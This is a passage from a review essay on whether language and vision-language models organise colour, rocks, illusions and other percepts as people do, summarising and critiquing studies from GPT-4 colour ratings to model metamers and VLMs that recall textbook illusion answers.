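| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB distance | 0.60 | 5.38% |
| Colour-atypical people | 0.57 | 7.53% |

GPT-4's table was so similar in structure to the human one that the procedure correctly matched 85 of the 93 colours without any labels, whereas guessing would match about one (1.08%). Neither baseline calculation gives a table that aligns with the human one, so it is unlikely that GPT-4 only did arithmetic on the codes. However, CIEDE2000 is a rather weak baseline, because its designers meant it for small differences, such as those between two batches of paint, and not for comparing red with blue.

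The colour-atypical group's ratings correlated with GPT-4's at 0.67, higher than the correlation between GPT-3.5 and people with typical vision. But the matching rate between the group and GPT-4 was 1.08%, exactly chance. People with red-green colour blindness confuse certain colours, such as green with brown or pink with grey, so we know their colour experience differs from most people's. The group's correlations, 0.67 with GPT-4 and 0.57 with other people, did not show this difference.

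A correlation between 0.6 and 0.7 is poor evidence that a model has the structure of human colour perception, because two groups with known differences in colour vision score about as high. A large share of the 4,278 pairs combine colours from different families, such as a red and a blue, which nearly everyone rates as different. A table that gets the families right will therefore correlate well with the human one even if it mixes up the shades within each family.

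The matching rate can also mislead in the other direction, by making a small difference look large. Suppose that in one table red and orange are 1 apart, orange and blue 2.4, and red and blue 2.5. In another table the last two values are swapped. The tables are nearly identical, with a Pearson correlation (which uses the values and not their ranks) of 0.99. But the best match now pairs red with orange and orange with red, and only blue is matched correctly. Something like this may have happened with GPT-3.5, whose wrong matches were mostly between similar colours. So although a high matching rate is strong evidence of shared structure, a low one doesn't show how much two structures differ.

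The colour-blind participants also bear on what language contributes. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* points out that the study's colour-blind population grows up with the same colour words and conventions as everyone else. Their ratings still differed from the majority's, whereas GPT-4, which has the language but no eyes, gives ratings that agree with the majority's. One explanation is that people with typical vision wrote most of the text and chose most of the hex codes, so the text preserves distinctions that a colour-blind reader can't check.

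The best result comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on images as well as text. GPT-3.5, which had only text, matched 11 colours out of 93. Images might explain the gap, but GPT-4 was also trained on more and better text. Marjieh and colleagues found that its advantage over the earlier models was about as large for pitch (0.16) as for colour (0.15), even though images don't show how pitches sound. When Kawakita and colleagues showed colour patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, its matching rate was slightly lower than with hex codes.

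### Colour circles inside the model

Kawakita and colleagues studied GPT-4's ratings, which are outputs, and had no access to its internal representations. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, examined the internal representations of smaller models with public parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen from 2024 and 2025. These models process text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers gave the models short prompts, such as "The description of the color given as" followed by a hex code, and recorded the list at the last piece of the prompt in every layer. They then calculated how different the lists were for each pair of colours and compared the results with human similarity data.

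The early layers showed little structure. In the middle layers the colours formed a circle much like the human one, but in most of the models it broke up towards the last layers. The structure of pitch and taste also peaked and faded, while the arrangement of emotions lasted longer. The structure may fade because the last layers have to prepare the next word, which requires a different organisation. A researcher who looked only at the final layer could easily have concluded that the models had no colour circle.

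This evidence about internal organisation is more direct than any rating, but still modest. For one dark red, the models' continuations included "maroon" and "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which can be calculated from the hex code. Some of the colour circle may come from that arithmetic. The tones lay along an arc from low to high, but their frequencies alone would give that order, and a flat map could not have shown a full helix. Singh and Chopra describe where the structure appears but do not test whether the models use it, and they warn against taking it as evidence of human-like perception.

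None of these studies covers the leading models of 2026. A model can only extract information that is in the text, and a better model could extract more of it, so these results are best read as a minimum for how much text contains about perception. Marjieh and colleagues present theirs this way.

### Do models need training with pictures?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, reached a less favourable conclusion from a different kind of data. Grounding means tying words to what they stand for through the senses or action. The researchers used 4,442 words that large groups of people had rated on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how exciting or concrete a thing is, aren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six measure how much people experience the thing through sight, touch, hearing, smell,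 taste or sensations inside the body. The other five concern actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or torso.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images. All four rated the same words. The first prompts produced replies that the models had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing. They then tested whether a model's ratings agreed with one person's ratings as well as another person's did. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that each model did worse.

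| Model | General scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Action scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM (text) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models passed on none of the sensory or action scales. GPT-4 did much better, though it still fell clearly short on hearing. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images made the difference, because GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in that improvement, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

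These comparisons can't isolate the effect of images, since the models also differ in size, text and later training, and the companies have published few details. In the same paper, DeepSeek-V3, a more recent model that learned only from text, performed about as well as GPT-4, which counts against images as the explanation. Xu and colleagues nonetheless take this result as further support for their conclusion, because DeepSeek-V3 also struggles with sensory and motor features.

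The ratings in Xu's study measure how much each sense matters to a concept, while the colour studies test relations between experiences within one sense. A model could do well at either and badly at the other, just as someone can know that people experience roses strongly through smell without knowing which other flowers smell like them.

The wording of the prompt could also matter. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of pictures and sounds, and told them to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described. The researchers recorded the models' internal states while the models wrote a 128-token continuation (tokens are words or pieces of words). They used these states to find each caption's nearest neighbours among the other captions, then counted how many were also neighbours in a vision model's representations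 of the pictures or an audio model's representations of the sounds.

The instruction to see raised the overlap with the vision model and lowered it with the audio model, and the instruction to hear did the opposite. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" with no instruction, the model wrote about Thailand and its neighbours, and the nearest captions included one for a species of lizard. With the instruction to see, it wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest captions were for other dishes. Adding random visual words to the captions reduced the overlap, so the visual details had to fit the scene.

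Wang and colleagues give this as a reason not to read too much into weak sensory ratings, since a model that must answer with a single number can't elaborate. The point about method is fair, but they compared language models with other models, not with people, and a vision model that groups dishes together may only be recognising food. Their result therefore doesn't show that the text-only models came any closer to representing how the dishes look to a diner.

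Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made a cleaner comparison between training with and without images. Developers build some vision-language models by training a text-only model further on pictures, so the two versions share most of their training history. The researchers wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, or which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree rotation. The models saw no pictures during the test.

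In all four pairs, the version with visual training scored higher, but by only 2.3 percentage points on average. The best of all the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% right, against 86% for a group of seven graduate students. The shortfall was entirely in the visual questions, where the students scored 85% and no model scored above 61%. On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% and the students 88%.

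People often write down which foods are bitter and which things have a strong scent, but rarely which way a rotated 7 faces. This explains the results better than the idea that models, which cannot smell, know more about smells than students do. The hardest visual questions were about symbols, bodies and geometry, and required working out the result of a movement. Failing them is better evidence about spatial reasoning than about knowledge of appearance. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

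A second task tested whether a model's internal representation of a sensory word was closer to that of a synonym than to that of an opposite. Many models put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", presumably because the first two look alike and appear in similar sentences. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest overall, at 72%. But CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to their captions, did best on visual words, with 75% against BERT's 70%. Visual training may help more when the training task ties words directly to what is in the picture.

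Text can carry a lot of visual information if someone looks at the picture first. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used text-only models to represent captions of 906 photographs. These representations predicted activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places almost as well as the best vision models did. They also matched people's judgements of the photographs' similarity better than vision-only models did. But a person or a vision-language model had to see each photograph to write its caption, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to see from text.

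### What blind people know about colour

The main evidence that language can teach someone about colour often comes from people who have been blind from birth. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults give nearly identical judgements of how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. Blind children also use colour words appropriately. Marjieh and colleagues connect their own findings to this research. Concluding that text should be enough for a language model, because blind people can learn about colour without seeing it, would go a step further.

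Blind people's knowledge of colour is uneven, however. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to group the same items. Kim and colleagues (2019) found that blind participants had much more trouble than sighted ones sorting animals by colour. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured things whose colour has no function. Language seems to convey the colours that people have a reason to mention.

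The inference from blind people to language models is also weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues note that blind people have other senses, which language models lack. A blind person can touch and taste a banana, and can ask a friend what "yellow" is like. Blind people also have human brains. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that in people blind from birth, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language, which may give them extra capacity for understanding it. Their success shows that a person can learn a lot about colour without sight, but not that text would be enough for a system with no senses.

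The gaps in blind people's knowledge also don't set a limit for language models. A large model learns from text that Xu and colleagues estimate would take a person 20,000 years to read, including hex codes beside descriptions of the things they colour. Blind people rarely get such exact information about shades. A blind person who memorised the codes and a good formula for comparing them could probably rate the similarity of colours much as sighted people do, but no one would conclude that she had begun to see them.

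Similar judgements can also come from different internal representations. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes research in which blind adults' brain activity differed between words for things they can't perceive, such as "rainbow", and words for things they can, such as "rain". Their response to "rainbow" also differed from their response to abstract words such as "freedom". If blind people can agree with sighted people about what visual words mean, despite having to represent those words without sight, then a language model's agreement with sighted people doesn't show how the model represents them.

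## Do vision models organise what they see as people do?

A language model can only learn about appearances that somebody has described. A vision model learns from pictures, so it could also pick up differences that nobody has put into words, such as those between two pieces of grey granite. But it might not organise those differences as people do.

### Rating 64,620 pairs of rocks

Rocks suit this question because they vary in many ways at once and most people have no names for the variations. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used photographs of 360 rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types. Vision-language models such as GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Scout rated how similar the two rocks looked in each of the 64,620 possible pairs, on a scale from 1 to 9.

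In an earlier experiment, people rated the same photographs of rocks, and researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into a map with eight dimensions. People also rated the rocks directly for seven properties, such as lightness and shininess, which correspond to seven of the dimensions. The eighth seems to be related to shape.

When Sanders and colleagues averaged the similarities by rock type, most models correlated strongly with people. The correlations for individual pairs were modest, probably because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. A single correlation across a whole table can also understate agreement. If a person's ratings and a model's both depend on lightness and shininess, but the person's depend more on lightness and the model's more on shininess, the ratings will differ even though both would put the rocks in the same order on either property.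 Sanders and colleagues therefore compared the maps one dimension at a time.

This takes an extra step, because the directions on a map made by scaling are arbitrary. The earlier colour square had red at (0, 0), yellow at (1, 0), green at (1, 1) and blue at (0, 1). Suppose a model's ratings give a map with red at (3, 1), yellow at (3, 3), green at (1, 3) and blue at (1, 1). No colour has the same coordinates on both maps, but the shapes are the same. If we slide the model's map until red is at (0, 0), give it a quarter turn clockwise and halve its size, every colour has the same coordinates as in the first square.

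Procrustes alignment finds the best adjustment of this kind when no perfect one exists. It looks for the smallest value of

Σ |hᵢ − (S R mᵢ + t)|²,

where hᵢ is the position of item i on the human map and mᵢ is its position on the model's map. R turns or flips the model's map, S stretches or shrinks each dimension, and t slides the whole map. Unlike the unsupervised alignment of the 93 colours, the procedure knows from the start which item is which, so it is an easier test. But the adjustment can't create much agreement by itself. For two eight-dimensional maps it has 44 adjustable numbers, while the 360 rocks have 2,880 coordinates between them.

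After the alignment, Sanders and colleagues correlated the rocks' positions on each dimension. The table includes CLIP and ResNet-50, two image models that gave no ratings. ResNet-50 learned to label photographs.

| Dimension | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Roughness | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
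| Shininess | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Organisation | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Strength of colour | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Hue (red to green) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Shape (probably) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| **Mean** | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o's ratings must have contained information that separates reddish rocks from greenish ones, but its eight-dimensional map lost most of it, which led to the low score for hue. When the researchers gave the map ten dimensions and aligned it with the human one, the correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. A larger map always has more freedom to fit, but two extra dimensions of random numbers would account for only about half a percent of the variation among 360 rocks. The low scores for CLIP and ResNet-50 also come from eight-dimensional maps, so they may partly have the same cause.

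### Predicting how people sort rocks

If a map captures how rocks look to people, it should also predict which rocks people mix up. Sanders and colleagues tested this with data from an experiment in which participants learned to sort igneous rocks into ten types. They used each map in a standard theory of categorisation, which assumes that people compare a new item with all the examples they remember. The similarity of two items falls with their distance (d) on the map as e^(−cd), where c sets the rate. The probability of choosing a category is the new item's total similarity to the examples in that category, divided by its total similarity to all examples.

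Suppose a new rock lies at distances 1 and 2 from two remembered granites, and at distances 2 and 3 from two remembered basalts. With c = 1, its similarity to the granites is 0.37 + 0.14 = 0.50 (the terms are rounded), and its similarity to the basalts is 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19. The theory predicts that people will call it granite about 73% of the time. Sanders and colleagues used a version that also allows for guessing and for how consistently people choose the more likely category.

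The theory accounted for 89.5% of the variation in people's choices with GPT-4o's map, 86.0% with Llama 4 Scout's, and 83.5% with the map made from human ratings. The other models' maps did worse than the human one, including that of Qwen2.5-VL-72B (75.7%), even though it had the best average match by dimension. When the researchers added five more rated properties and let the theory weight every dimension, GPT-4o's map still beat the human one, but by less (92.8% against 92.1%), and Llama 4 Scout's fell just behind the human one.

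Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o gives a "denoised" version of human perception. This is plausible, because the human map was a weak baseline, with only one or two ratings for most pairs. But GPT-4o's knowledge of geology could also explain the result. The participants were learning the correct geological types, so a map that put rocks of the same type unusually close together would predict their choices well. GPT-4o may have recognised two rocks as granite, for example, and rated them as more alike for that reason, regardless of how they look to a beginner. Collecting many more human ratings of pairs from the same type would show whether GPT-4o exaggerates their similarity.

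The VLMs' ratings are also outputs, so they don't directly show how the models arrange pictures internally. Sanders and colleagues measured distances between internal states only for the image models, which matched people less well. They suggest the difference arises because a VLM rating a pair processes both pictures together and can compare them, while the distance between two separately recorded states includes no comparison. A VLM may therefore work out a human-like similarity when asked, without having stored the pictures in a human-like arrangement.

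Rocks are also a limited test of appearance because a rock that looks light usually is light. A model that measured the physical properties of the photographs well enough would therefore match people on most of the dimensions. To separate appearance from physical properties, an experimenter needs a stimulus that stays the same while its appearance changes.

### A still object that seems to shift

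Someone who stares at a waterfall for a minute and then looks at the bank will see the rocks drift upwards. This motion aftereffect also changes where things seem to be. After someone watches movement to the right, a still object appears slightly to the left of its real position.

Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) used this effect in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position…*. Their 40 greyscale test images each showed one object, such as a bear or a chair, against a natural background. Of the 79 online participants, 35 saw only the test images. The others first watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, then again for 3 seconds before each image. The stripes drifted right for 22 of them and left for the other 22. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second, and participants then clicked where the object's centre had been.

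After rightward motion, the clicks moved 0.20 degrees to the left on average (p < 0.001). After leftward motion, they moved 0.13 degrees to the right (p = 0.004). The images were 8 degrees wide, so the total difference of 0.33 degrees is about 4% of an image's width. The clicks did not move reliably up or down.

Different people did each condition, so a shift like this in one condition could come from a group that tended to click too far left. Such a tendency is a less likely explanation for two shifts in opposite directions that both agree with a well-known illusion.

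The researchers also recorded from electrodes in two macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway important for recognising objects. They trained a simple read-out, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, to estimate the object's position when the monkeys had not been watching motion. They then showed the monkeys 3 seconds of drifting stripes before each image and applied the read-out without retraining it. Since the image and the read-out were the same as before, any shift in the estimate had to come from a change in the neurons' activity.

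The estimates moved 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion (p < 0.001) and 0.14 degrees to the right after leftward motion, but the second shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). The overall difference was in the same direction as in humans and larger, at 0.84 degrees. The evidence from the monkeys is therefore good for rightward motion but weak for leftward motion. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, not indicate where the object was, so the experiment doesn't establish that they used the displaced position signal in their neurons.

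Yakubovskaya and colleagues trained the same kind of read-out on artificial networks, and some of these networks represented an object's physical position very well. For horizontal position, estimates from VGG-16, an object-recognition network, correlated with the true values at 0.84, compared with about 0.60 for estimates from the IT neurons.

Most of these networks process each picture independently, so the same picture always gives the same internal state, and no shift is possible. The researchers therefore measured how quickly activity in IT fades during the drifting stripes, and made the activity of the networks' units fade in the same way to imitate the neurons' fatigue. They also tested SlowFast, which learned to recognise actions in videos, and ConvRNN, which has feedback between its layers.

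| | Difference between the two motion conditions |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33° |
| Macaque IT cortex | 0.84° |
| AlexNet, with fading | −0.0002° |
| VGG-16, with fading | 0.0006° |
| ResNet-18, with fading | 0.0018° |
| ViT-L32, with fading | 0.0003° |
| SimCLR ResNet-50, with fading | 0.0012° |
| SlowFast | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN | −0.0016° |

SlowFast's difference is in the same direction as people's but only about 6% as large. In every other network, the object effectively stayed at its physical position. A robot needs that position to pick up the object, but these networks fail as models of where the object appears to be.

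The fading made the networks' position estimates less consistent, as adaptation did for the neurons, but it did not push the estimates to one side. Yakubovskaya and colleagues conclude that the illusion depends on which units weaken after which motion, and that a general loss of activity isn't enough. They also calculated how the monkeys' neural responses changed after each kind of motion, and applied the same change to the states of three networks. The estimates then shifted as people's do. This shows that a network's states can hold a displaced position, but the change that produced the displacement came from the monkeys' neural responses.

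The study tested standard research models, the oldest from 2012, but no VLMs or recent large video models. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) therefore goes beyond the evidence when it presents the result as a limit of today's leading vision systems. A model that can use several seconds of video could in principle learn an effect of earlier motion, although ordinary training doesn't obviously reward it for misjudging where a still object is.

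### Images that only a model treats as the same

Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart. For example, a screen can mix red and green light to look the same as yellow light of a single wavelength, because both have the same effect on the three kinds of cone in the eye. Metamers therefore show which physical differences a visual system discards.

Networks have metamers too. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather and colleagues (2023) made them as follows:

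1. Show the network a natural image (x₀), and record the activity at one of its stages, f(x₀).
2. Start with an image of random noise (x).
3. Change the pixels of x a little at a time to make |f(x) − f(x₀)|² smaller, until the activity at that stage is nearly the same for both images.
4. Check that the network gives both images the same label.

In a network without feedback, each stage receives input only from earlier stages, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage, and the network gives the same answer for both. If the network discarded only what human vision discards, a person would recognise the same object in both images.

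Feather and colleagues asked people to say what the synthetic images showed. They ran the same test with spoken words for networks that process sound. Metamers from the late stages of the networks were often completely unrecognisable to people. An image that a network treated as equivalent to a photograph of an animal could look like coloured static to a person.

Comparisons of similarity structures can easily miss this kind of failure because they only test whether a model separates a chosen set of items as people do. A model could arrange photographs of 360 rocks correctly and still place an image of static right next to one of the granites. Comparing more photographs of rocks would not reveal the error.

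Networks trained on the same task usually failed to recognise each other's metamers, and the metamers that other networks recognised best tended to be the ones that people recognised best. If the networks discarded only what is irrelevant to recognising objects, they should have recognised each other's metamers. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network also ignores some differences that other networks do not. Training the networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels made their metamers more recognisable, but a gap remained. How well a network predicted brain activity did not indicate how recognisable its metamers were.

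The test gives stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. A person may recognise a cat in a model's metamer even if it looks nothing like the original photograph, so a metamer that people can recognise is not necessarily a metamer for them.

Later work has continued to look for stimuli beyond the usual photographs. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, a review by Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), cites recent evidence that networks that predict brain responses to natural scenes well can fail on synthetic images. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model's internal responses should be as close to a person's as one person's are to another's.

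### Networks that reproduce illusions

Some networks depart from the physical stimulus in the same way people do. One of the best-known examples involves the rotating snakes, a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. The neurophysiologist Eiji Watanabe and his colleagues showed it to PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video, and PredNet reproduced the illusory motion (Medical Xpress, *Illusory motion reproduced by deep neural networks trained for prediction*, 2018). It had learned from ordinary videos that contained no illusions.

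Researchers gave PredNet 20 identical frames of a still picture that appears to people to rotate, let it predict further frames, and measured the movement between the predicted frames. An accurate prediction would contain no movement, but PredNet's frames rotated in the direction that people see. According to Discover Magazine's *Optical Illusions Can Trick Artificial Intelligence, Just Like They Fool Us*, PredNet predicted no movement for a version of the picture that looks still to people.

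Watanabe takes this as support for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects the errors. On this view, people see the snakes turn because they see part of the prediction. PredNet's result is stronger evidence than an answer in words, since PredNet has no language and could not have read about the illusion.

But *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (2023) reports that the same trained network, PredNet, predicted no rotation for a greyscale version of the snakes, which people still see rotate. Training new networks on greyscale videos did not fix the problem. The movement in PredNet's predictions seems to depend on colour, unlike the human illusion.

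The human illusion also seems to need eye movements. Susana Martínez-Conde, a neuroscientist who studies perception, told Discover Magazine that the snakes stop if the viewer's eyes are completely still. PredNet gets the same frame 20 times, with no equivalent of eye movements. People also differ in whether they see the motion. In a 2026 study that the magazine describes, everyone in a group with an average age of about 23 saw it, but only 16% of a group with an average age of 74 did, so a model of how the snakes look would have to specify whose perception it represents. The human illusion also has no agreed explanation. In *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, Cheng, Rosario and colleagues list several candidates, including differences in how fast neurons respond to high and low contrast, and suggest that more than one may contribute.

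Watanabe, with Kyohei Ueda and Lana Sinapayen, has since used an artificial neural network to study Benham's top, a disk with a black-and-white pattern on which people see faint colours when it spins (National Institute for Basic Biology, 2026). *Predictive Networks Generate Motion-Induced Color Illusions* reports that networks trained to predict natural videos produced such colours from colourless input, without explicit colour information in their training. According to Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026), the network's colours changed with the position of the black arcs and the direction of the spin, as they do for people.

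The change in tint when the disk spins the other way matters more than the colours themselves, because a network is much less likely to reproduce it by accident. A tint alone could come from a small imbalance between the network's red, green and blue outputs.

The finding doesn't settle where the human colours come from. *Benham's Top* traces them to the retina, where cells that carry colour signals respond to the flickering pattern at different rates and inhibit their neighbours, though it adds that nobody knows for certain. If that account is right, a predictive network produces similar colours by a different mechanism, so it would be useful for modelling which colours people see but would do poorly at explaining why.

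Other networks reproduce an illusion because their designers built them to. When two sets of parallel lines meet slightly out of step, people see a sharp edge along the join, though no line is drawn there. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception of abutting grating illusory contours* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which networks learn to recognise ordinary handwritten digits and are then shown digits outlined only by such edges. In earlier research, most of 109 networks did little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues designed a network with feedback from later stages to earlier ones, as in the visual cortex, and trained it to detect edges as well. It recognised considerably more of the digits than other leading models.

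This supports the idea that feedback helps, although the training on edges complicates the comparison. The score also counts correct digits, so a network could recognise a 6 from the ends of the lines without representing the continuous edge that people report seeing.

### Training on human judgments

Researchers can train a network to have human-like structure instead of waiting for it to emerge. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), led from Google DeepMind, did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They started with millions of choices that people had made in the odd-one-out task with pictures of 1,854 objects. These are very few pictures for training a large network, which could easily learn the answers for them and lose much of what it had learned from others.

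To solve this, they first trained a small addition to a large vision model, leaving the model itself unchanged, so that the two together predicted the human choices. This combined model, the "teacher", then made odd-one-out choices for a much larger collection of pictures that no one had judged. Finally, they trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's choices, which reorganised those models' internal representations.

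The retrained models matched several sets of human judgments more closely, including some not used in training. They also got better at learning new categories from a few examples and at handling unfamiliar kinds of pictures. So models can learn more of the structure of human judgments than they do from standard training, and can apply it to new pictures.

It is less clear how much of that structure concerns appearance. People's choices among everyday objects depend heavily on what the objects are. Given a cat, a dog and a ginger cushion, most people will pick the cushion as the odd one out, even if it has the same colour and texture as the cat. A model trained on such choices may get better at grouping related objects while learning little about how a particular shade or texture looks. Training on choices among unfamiliar stimuli, such as colour patches or the rocks, would put more weight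 on appearance.

### Do capable models converge?

Networks with different designs and tasks often develop similar representations, even without training on human judgments. The representations in language models resemble those in vision models, and both resemble those in the human brain to some extent. The best-known explanation, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), is that all sufficiently capable systems approach the same representation because they are modelling the same world. On this view, the differences between them are mostly errors, which should shrink with more data and larger models.

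If this is right, general progress might be enough to produce human-like organisation. But the hypothesis is that models converge on how the world is, and things don't always appear to people as they are. The checker shadow is consistent with the hypothesis, because square B really does have lighter paint, and a system that models surfaces well should represent it as light. The motion aftereffect is harder to explain, because the object has not moved, so representing the world more accurately would not lead a system to represent the object as displaced.

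Bosch and colleagues reject the hypothesis for broader reasons. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but it doesn't see red. In Bosch and colleagues' view, a system's representations depend on its constraints, including its senses, goals, surroundings and the energy it can use. Two systems' representations will be similar where their constraints overlap, and neither system is closer to a single ideal.

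They argue that this explains why systems differ systematically. Bees' vision differs from human vision by more than noise, and people with red-green colour blindness differ from other people in predictable ways. Many networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Models also rarely reach the noise ceiling, so they are missing something that people share.

The resemblance between networks and people may come partly from the training data. Bosch and colleagues point out that the networks have a very human *Umwelt*, since they learn from photographs that people chose to take and labels that people chose to give. The measurements can also exaggerate the resemblance. Many studies predict brain activity from a weighted combination of a network's units, and they fit so many weights that quite different networks can get similar scores.

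Greater ability doesn't reliably bring models closer to people. *Pixels over Symbols* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on tasks such as deciding whether two objects seen at different times matched. The vision-language models were about as accurate as people or better, but most of the image-based networks that the researchers trained on the tasks came closer to the human pattern of responses. These tasks depend on memory as well as perception, so the results are only indirect evidence about appearance.

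A defender of convergence can reply that today's models are unfinished and that their systematic errors will also disappear in time. The Umwelt hypothesis has its own weakness, because it lists so many constraints that one can nearly always find an overlap after the fact to explain why two systems agree. Bosch and colleagues propose testing the two views by training networks under much less human conditions, with other senses, other goals and data that people did not select. If such networks still arranged the world as people do, a shared *Umwelt* would not easily explain it.

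## When a model reports an illusion, does it respond to the picture or recall the answer?

Unlike PredNet, a vision-language model could have been trained on text about an illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines have the same length, but the one that ends in tails (>—<) looks longer than the one that ends in arrowheads (<—>). Textbooks and web pages usually print this figure, which dates from 1889, next to an explanation. A model trained on those pages may have learned both that the lines are equal and that one looks longer. It could then give the physically correct answer or the human-like one, whichever the question seems to call for, without comparing the lines in the image.

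In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo the multiple-choice questions from VIA-Bench, their test of illusions and visual oddities, without the pictures. It got 88% right on motion illusions, where guessing would get 33%, and 61% on geometric illusions, where guessing would get 30%. A still picture never moves, and the lines in a famous figure are usually equal, so much of the answer can be inferred from the question. On colour illusions, where a typical question asks what number is embedded in a pattern, GPT-4 Turbo did no better than guessing.

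Models given the pictures scored up to 69% overall (Gemini 3 Pro), compared with 93% for people. But several of them did worse on motion illusions than GPT-4 Turbo did without the pictures, so a good score in that category is not evidence that a model used the picture.

### Pictures that only resemble illusions

One way to detect recall is to alter a famous illusion so that the usual answer is wrong. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, did this with ten illusions. He drew Müller-Lyer figures whose lines plainly differ in length, and he replaced the ambiguous duck-rabbit drawing with an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when Ullman began his questions with "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the plain control pictures.

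A person who knows the checker shadow illusion might also glance at an altered copy and say that the two squares are equal. Ullman grants this, but points out that the person would see the mistake on a closer look.

The problem isn't specific to illusions. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models that could all count the stripes of an Adidas logo and the legs of a chicken. They then added a fourth stripe or a third leg. Across seven kinds of altered pictures, the models averaged 17% correct, and about three-quarters of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. The pictures included six classic illusions, which the models saw in original and altered forms, and on these they performed at chance. A model that always gives the textbook answer would also score at chance, because it would be right about every original and wrong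 about every altered copy.

In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked separately about actual and apparent features, for example which of two circles is bigger and which appears bigger. Earlier tests had not separated these questions. GPT-4o answered both correctly for 21 of 28 genuine illusions (75%). The majority answers of 52 people were correct on both questions for only 62.5% of the illusions they saw, because people often misjudged the actual features, especially colours.

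GPT-4o therefore seemed to understand illusions better than people do. The researchers then showed it fake versions of those 21 pictures, in which the circle that looks bigger really is bigger. People got both questions right every time, but GPT-4o did so for only 3 pictures. For 17 others, it correctly said which circle looked bigger but wrongly said the two were the same size.

A model that had memorised "they look different but are the same" would produce this pattern. Both parts of that phrase are correct for a genuine illusion, but only "they look different" is correct for a fake. GPT-4o's correct answers about appearance are therefore weak evidence that it registered how the circles look.

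### Making the lines unequal

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, turned this idea into a larger and more controlled test called VI-Probe. It covers 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation, and the researchers ran it on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. They used four main kinds of picture, which for the Müller-Lyer illusion are:

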